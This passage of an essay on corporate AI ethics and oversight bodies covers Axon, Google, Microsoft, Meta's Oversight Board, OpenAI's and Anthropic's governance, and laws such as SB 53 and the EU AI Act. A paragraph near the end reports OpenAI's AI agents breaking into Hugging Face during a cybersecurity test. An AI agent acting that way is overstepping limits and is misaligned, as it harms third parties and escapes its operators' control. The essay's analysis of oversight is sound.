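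In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto lab, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had observed in Canada. She also argued that it had no legal basis. The chair of the police commission disputed this, and expected the police to report on the trial before taking any further action. McLeod was still reviewing the assessment that April. Neither her findings nor a police report appears to have come out by early December 2026.

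Axon announced its next camera, the Body 5, on 24 October 2026, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Axon (2026) did not list face recognition among its features but did not rule it out, and advertised the extra computing power as room for future AI features. The more expensive Pro version can identify people from their driving licences, which an officer scans with a close-focus lens to check for warrants without going back to the car. Axon had not yet given a date for general sale.

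The board's advice helped keep face recognition off Axon's cameras for about six years, which matters because Axon supplies so many police forces. After the board was replaced, critics of the Edmonton trial used its published reasons to argue that Axon was going back on expert advice. But Axon didn't need anyone else's agreement to announce the drones, replace the board or resume work on face recognition.

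### Google's researchers and DeepMind's board

Google also had ethics specialists on its staff, who were much closer to its research than ATEAC would have been. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led an AI ethics team there. In late 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions.

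Google replied in December that it accepted Gebru's resignation immediately, but she says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google received it one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru criticised its treatment of women and minorities.

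Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her own messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

The two sides still disagree about why the women left, and Google may have had a real complaint about how Mitchell handled documents. But an ethics team cannot be an independent critic if it needs its employer's permission to publish. Axon's outside advisers were freer to speak, since they had other jobs and could discuss any product that was already public.

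DeepMind's founders had asked for its undisclosed ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014. They also spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed. The month before, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had told staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work. Legal independence might have ended Google's power to overrule DeepMind on some questions, but Google kept that power under the executive-led board.

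On 4 February 2025 Google also removed the list of uses it would not pursue from its AI Principles, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance it had made after Project Maven. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In the new text, Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

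By then Google reviewed its AI work mainly through internal bodies. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and products against the AI Principles, and a separate council deals with the risks of more powerful future systems. Under the safety framework published in 2025, councils like these also review Google's plans when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. They can influence products in a way ATEAC probably could not, but their members work for the company they review. By 2025 Google had not announced another outside council like ATEAC.

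### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team but kept its other ethics groups. The team had helped designers and engineers turn the company's principles into products. It had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023, during wider layoffs, the technology newsletter Platformer reported. In a recording Platformer obtained, a Microsoft executive had told the team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

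The team had warned that an image generator built on OpenAI's technology could harm artists by copying their styles. Former employees said Microsoft launched a test version without adopting their proposed safeguards. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the concerns.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and the Aether committee, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in that office and across its product teams. Its ethics work therefore continued in 2023, contrary to what some headlines implied. But it lost people whose daily job was to apply the rules to designs, just as it was rushing out products based on a new technology.

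### Telling a serious office from a symbolic one

Biddle and colleagues propose a way for outsiders to judge company ethics groups before a crisis. It is based on a 1971 theory of why some departments have power over others. In their view, an ethics office has power only if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is central to the company's work. It is central if its work is tied into that of other departments and if closing it would quickly and seriously disrupt the company. Without power, they argue, the office is merely symbolic, however able or sincere its members are.

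To find out whether an office has power, they would ask whether projects need its approval, whether it has ever rejected one, and whether other departments follow its decisions. They would also ask about its budget, who can dismiss its members, and whether members can criticise the company in public.

Axon's old board did well on several of these points. It reduced uncertainty by working out which uses of a new technology the public might reject, and had expertise Axon lacked. Its members were paid and could speak publicly within limits. But no project needed its approval. When most of the board left, Axon paused one early-stage programme, set up a new council within about three months and carried on with its main business. The board was not central in Biddle and colleagues' sense, so on a strict reading it was symbolic.

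That verdict seems too harsh, given what happened to face recognition in 2019. Biddle and colleagues start from the idea that power means getting others to do what they otherwise would not, and Axon's board probably did that. They allow that a powerless office might do some good, but their example is one that puts up posters about social responsibility, which does far less than advice that helps stop a product. Their test is better at predicting whether an office's influence will survive a conflict with management. On that question, it gives the right answer for Axon's board and probably for Microsoft's closed team.

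The test is harder to apply to Axon's current council because so little about it is public. For such cases, Biddle and colleagues suggest that a company advertising its ethics work owes people answers about it, and that failing to answer is some evidence of ethics washing, though not proof. Axon advertised the council when it announced both the Edmonton trial and the Body 5. The company could address much of the suspicion by publishing what the council advised about Edmonton, or by naming a product it dropped because the council objected.

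## Bodies with formal power and rules from outside, 2020 to 2026

Both of Axon's boards could only advise, so they can't show what happens when overseers are able to overrule a company. Three other bodies have had some power of that kind. Meta's Oversight Board is the only one that resembles an AI ethics board. The nonprofit board that controls OpenAI governs it directly, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the company's directors.

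In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) drew on the failures of ATEAC and Axon's first board to set out five choices a company must make. The first is what the board is responsible for, such as advising directors, reviewing AI models before release or protecting whistleblowers. The second is its legal structure, above all whether it is part of the company or a separate entity. The other three are who its members are and how they join and leave, how it votes and whether its votes are binding, and what money, information and outside expertise it gets.

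ATEAC failed over its choice of members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a committee with enough time and expertise should usually choose a board's first members. Axon's board broke up over decision-making, because the company could go ahead without the board's approval.

Whether a board can bind the company depends largely on its legal structure. Managers can disband an internal committee whenever they like, but a separate entity can sign a contract with the company that makes its decisions legally enforceable. This partly answers a question the experts of 2019 had left open: what would make a company honour a refusal that hurt its business? The answer is only partial because the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues also list pressures that need no contract: the board can publish its decision, its members can resign,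 and employees can threaten to leave. The researchers expected few companies to accept a binding board and knew of only one that had.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Meta pays into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. Meta appoints the trustees, who appoint the members, but a committee of the Board now proposes new members. Members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice.

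Under its charter, the Board decides whether an individual post stays up, and Meta must comply. It can only make recommendations on wider policy, and Meta must reply to them publicly within 60 days. Meta has done both, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years.

The Oversight Board's binding power covers very few cases. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions that year, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. The Board can also be slow. In April 2025 it ordered Meta to remove three posts that had supported riots in Britain the previous summer.

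Its advice has probably affected far more people. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The word accounted for more removals than any other. After Meta adopted most of the Board's proposed changes, the number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. This figure only compares two periods, so events in the news may explain some of the rise.

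By 18 August 2025, the Board could confirm from published information that Meta had at least partly carried out about a third of its recommendations, 60 of them fully and 47 partly. Meta was working on another 89. It said it had carried out 47 more, or was already doing what they asked, but had published no proof. It had declined 46 and omitted or reframed 26. The annual report's headline figure of 74% includes work in progress. The five-year review goes further and says that Meta "has implemented 75%", which the Board's own table does not support.

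Even a recommendation that Meta says it has carried out may not achieve what the Board wanted. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta for a way to measure its work on elections and for published results. Meta said in June 2025 that it had a framework, but on 20 October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public metrics on how well its enforcement worked. By then, Meta had mistakenly acted against an account of the American "No Kings" protest movement and against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

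The Board had no part in Meta's most important policy change of these years. On 7 January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced that in the United States it would replace outside fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write. Meta did not consult the Board first, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. That April, in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board criticised the changes as "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and issued 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess the effect of the new rules on human rights. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reported that Meta would not commit to removing the word from its rules, or to three other recommendations in the same case.

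Meta did ask the Board for advice before taking Community Notes abroad. In March 2026 the Board warned against introducing them under repressive governments or during conflicts, and said they should not simply replace fact-checking. In September Meta began testing them in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. The International Fact-Checking Network said Meta was disregarding the Board's advice, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. That criticism is a little early, because users can't see the notes during the test and fact-checking continues. But Meta has said it plans to move away from the fact-checkers if the test goes well.

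The Board's other weakness is its funding. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has paid in, but it doesn't have to pay more. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the budget, was referring fewer cases and might stop paying after 2028. A month later the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced that new money from Meta would secure the Board's work through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, put the amount at $13 million. Quartz (2026) noted that Meta had so far transferred only half of the 2028 money.

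The legal scholar Evelyn Douek observes that the Board has power over Meta "only insofar and for as long as Meta permits it to". But Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, also credits it with meaningful independence and real reforms. Both judgments seem right. The Board has often said publicly that Meta is wrong, but Meta decided for itself whether the largest change to its rules fell within the Board's remit.

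### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI's directors had far more power than that. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, it left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive. Their duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return, and the crisis endangered a planned sale of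 employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On 21 November the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Earlier that year, Schuett and colleagues had listed the threat of staff leaving as something that could make a company obey its ethics board. At OpenAI, the staff used that threat against the board. No one disputed the directors' legal right to dismiss Altman, but if the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly any employees.

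The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, which announced in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These findings make it too simple to conclude that money always defeats safety. The old directors had also hurt their own cause by telling the staff so little, and Vincent's complaint about opacity applies to overseers as well. The directors may have known too little themselves, since one of them, Helen Toner, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

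OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When the restructuring was completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit), and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all the corporation's directors, so on paper it can still have a chief executive dismissed.

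The Foundation's safety and security committee can also require safeguards or halt a model's release. Delaware's attorney general made this a condition of not opposing the restructuring, which gives the committee firmer backing than a company's own promise. In 2019, some experts wanted ethics boards to have a similar power to reject projects. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but he would not say whether it had ever stopped one.

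The Foundation's independence from the company is more doubtful. When the restructuring took effect, all of its directors except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the corporation's board. To overrule the corporation, most of them would therefore have to overrule a board they also sat on. The next board to dismiss a chief executive would also still depend on the staff and investors who reversed the 2023 dismissal.

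### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and develops the Claude models, has tried to build public purpose into how it chooses its directors. In 2023 it described a trust whose members would have no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose their own successors and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some directors. The share of the board they elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years.

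The Trust therefore has no direct say over whether Anthropic releases a model. It acts through the directors it elects, who can replace the chief executive but also have to run a business. It has elected directors at least twice, choosing Jay Kreps, the head of a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic listed them on a board of six, alongside the sibling co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi, and Chris Liddell, who had just joined.

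Zach Stein-Perlman set out the main doubts in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but had not published the agreement or the size of that majority, so outsiders couldn't tell how easily investors could remove the Trust's check on them. Anthropic had explained the provision as a safeguard in case an untested arrangement went wrong. That is reasonable, but investors could also use the provision if the arrangement worked and they disliked the result.

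The trustees' independence from the company is also open to some question. Anthropic (2026) called the Trust "an independent body" when it announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had become a trustee. He stepped down later that year to join the company, and the Trust will choose his successor, according to Anthropic. There is no sign that he was lenient, but people who might later work for a company have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A longer gap between the two roles would remove the suspicion of leniency.

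No known clash with management has tested the Trust. It might do better than OpenAI's old board in a crisis, because it can change the directors gradually. But it would face the same difficulty if staff and investors took management's side.

### Laws in force

Vincent's remedy was law, which does not depend on a company's consent. In April 2019, such laws were mostly proposals. Since then, California and the European Union have both passed laws that regulate how AI developers govern themselves.

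California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of the models that take the most computing power to train, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping to cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The framework must explain how they test for such risks, how they use outside assessors, and how they use internal governance to make sure staff follow the rules. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and keep directors informed of those reports. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents to the state.

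SB 53 does not require an ethics board, and it leaves most of the framework's content to the company, but the company must follow what it has written. This addresses Wagner's complaint in Vincent's article that a company could sign up to principles and carry on as before. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For companies of this size, the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is harder to break.

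The EU's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies should do this, including who is responsible for risk at each level of management and when outsiders should evaluate a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

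The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. No company ethics board has had such power over its own company's products, and a developer cannot dissolve the Commission or stop funding it.

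Other parts of the Act have not yet taken effect. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, will need a quality management system that makes named managers and staff accountable. An amendment postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. National authorities will do most of the enforcement.

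### Promises and a lawsuit

The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 companies signed a set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump, whose administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

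Outside auditors could see much more than ATEAC would have seen in four meetings. Their value will depend on what the companies must show them, whether they can publish what they find, and what happens to a company that fails. As of early December 2026, the deadline had not passed. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline it had agreed to would not be breaking the law.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

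The suit could force OpenAI to disclose evidence and defend its conduct before a judge, which none of the company bodies described here can do. So far its claims are unproven, as the housing charge against Facebook was when Vincent cited it.
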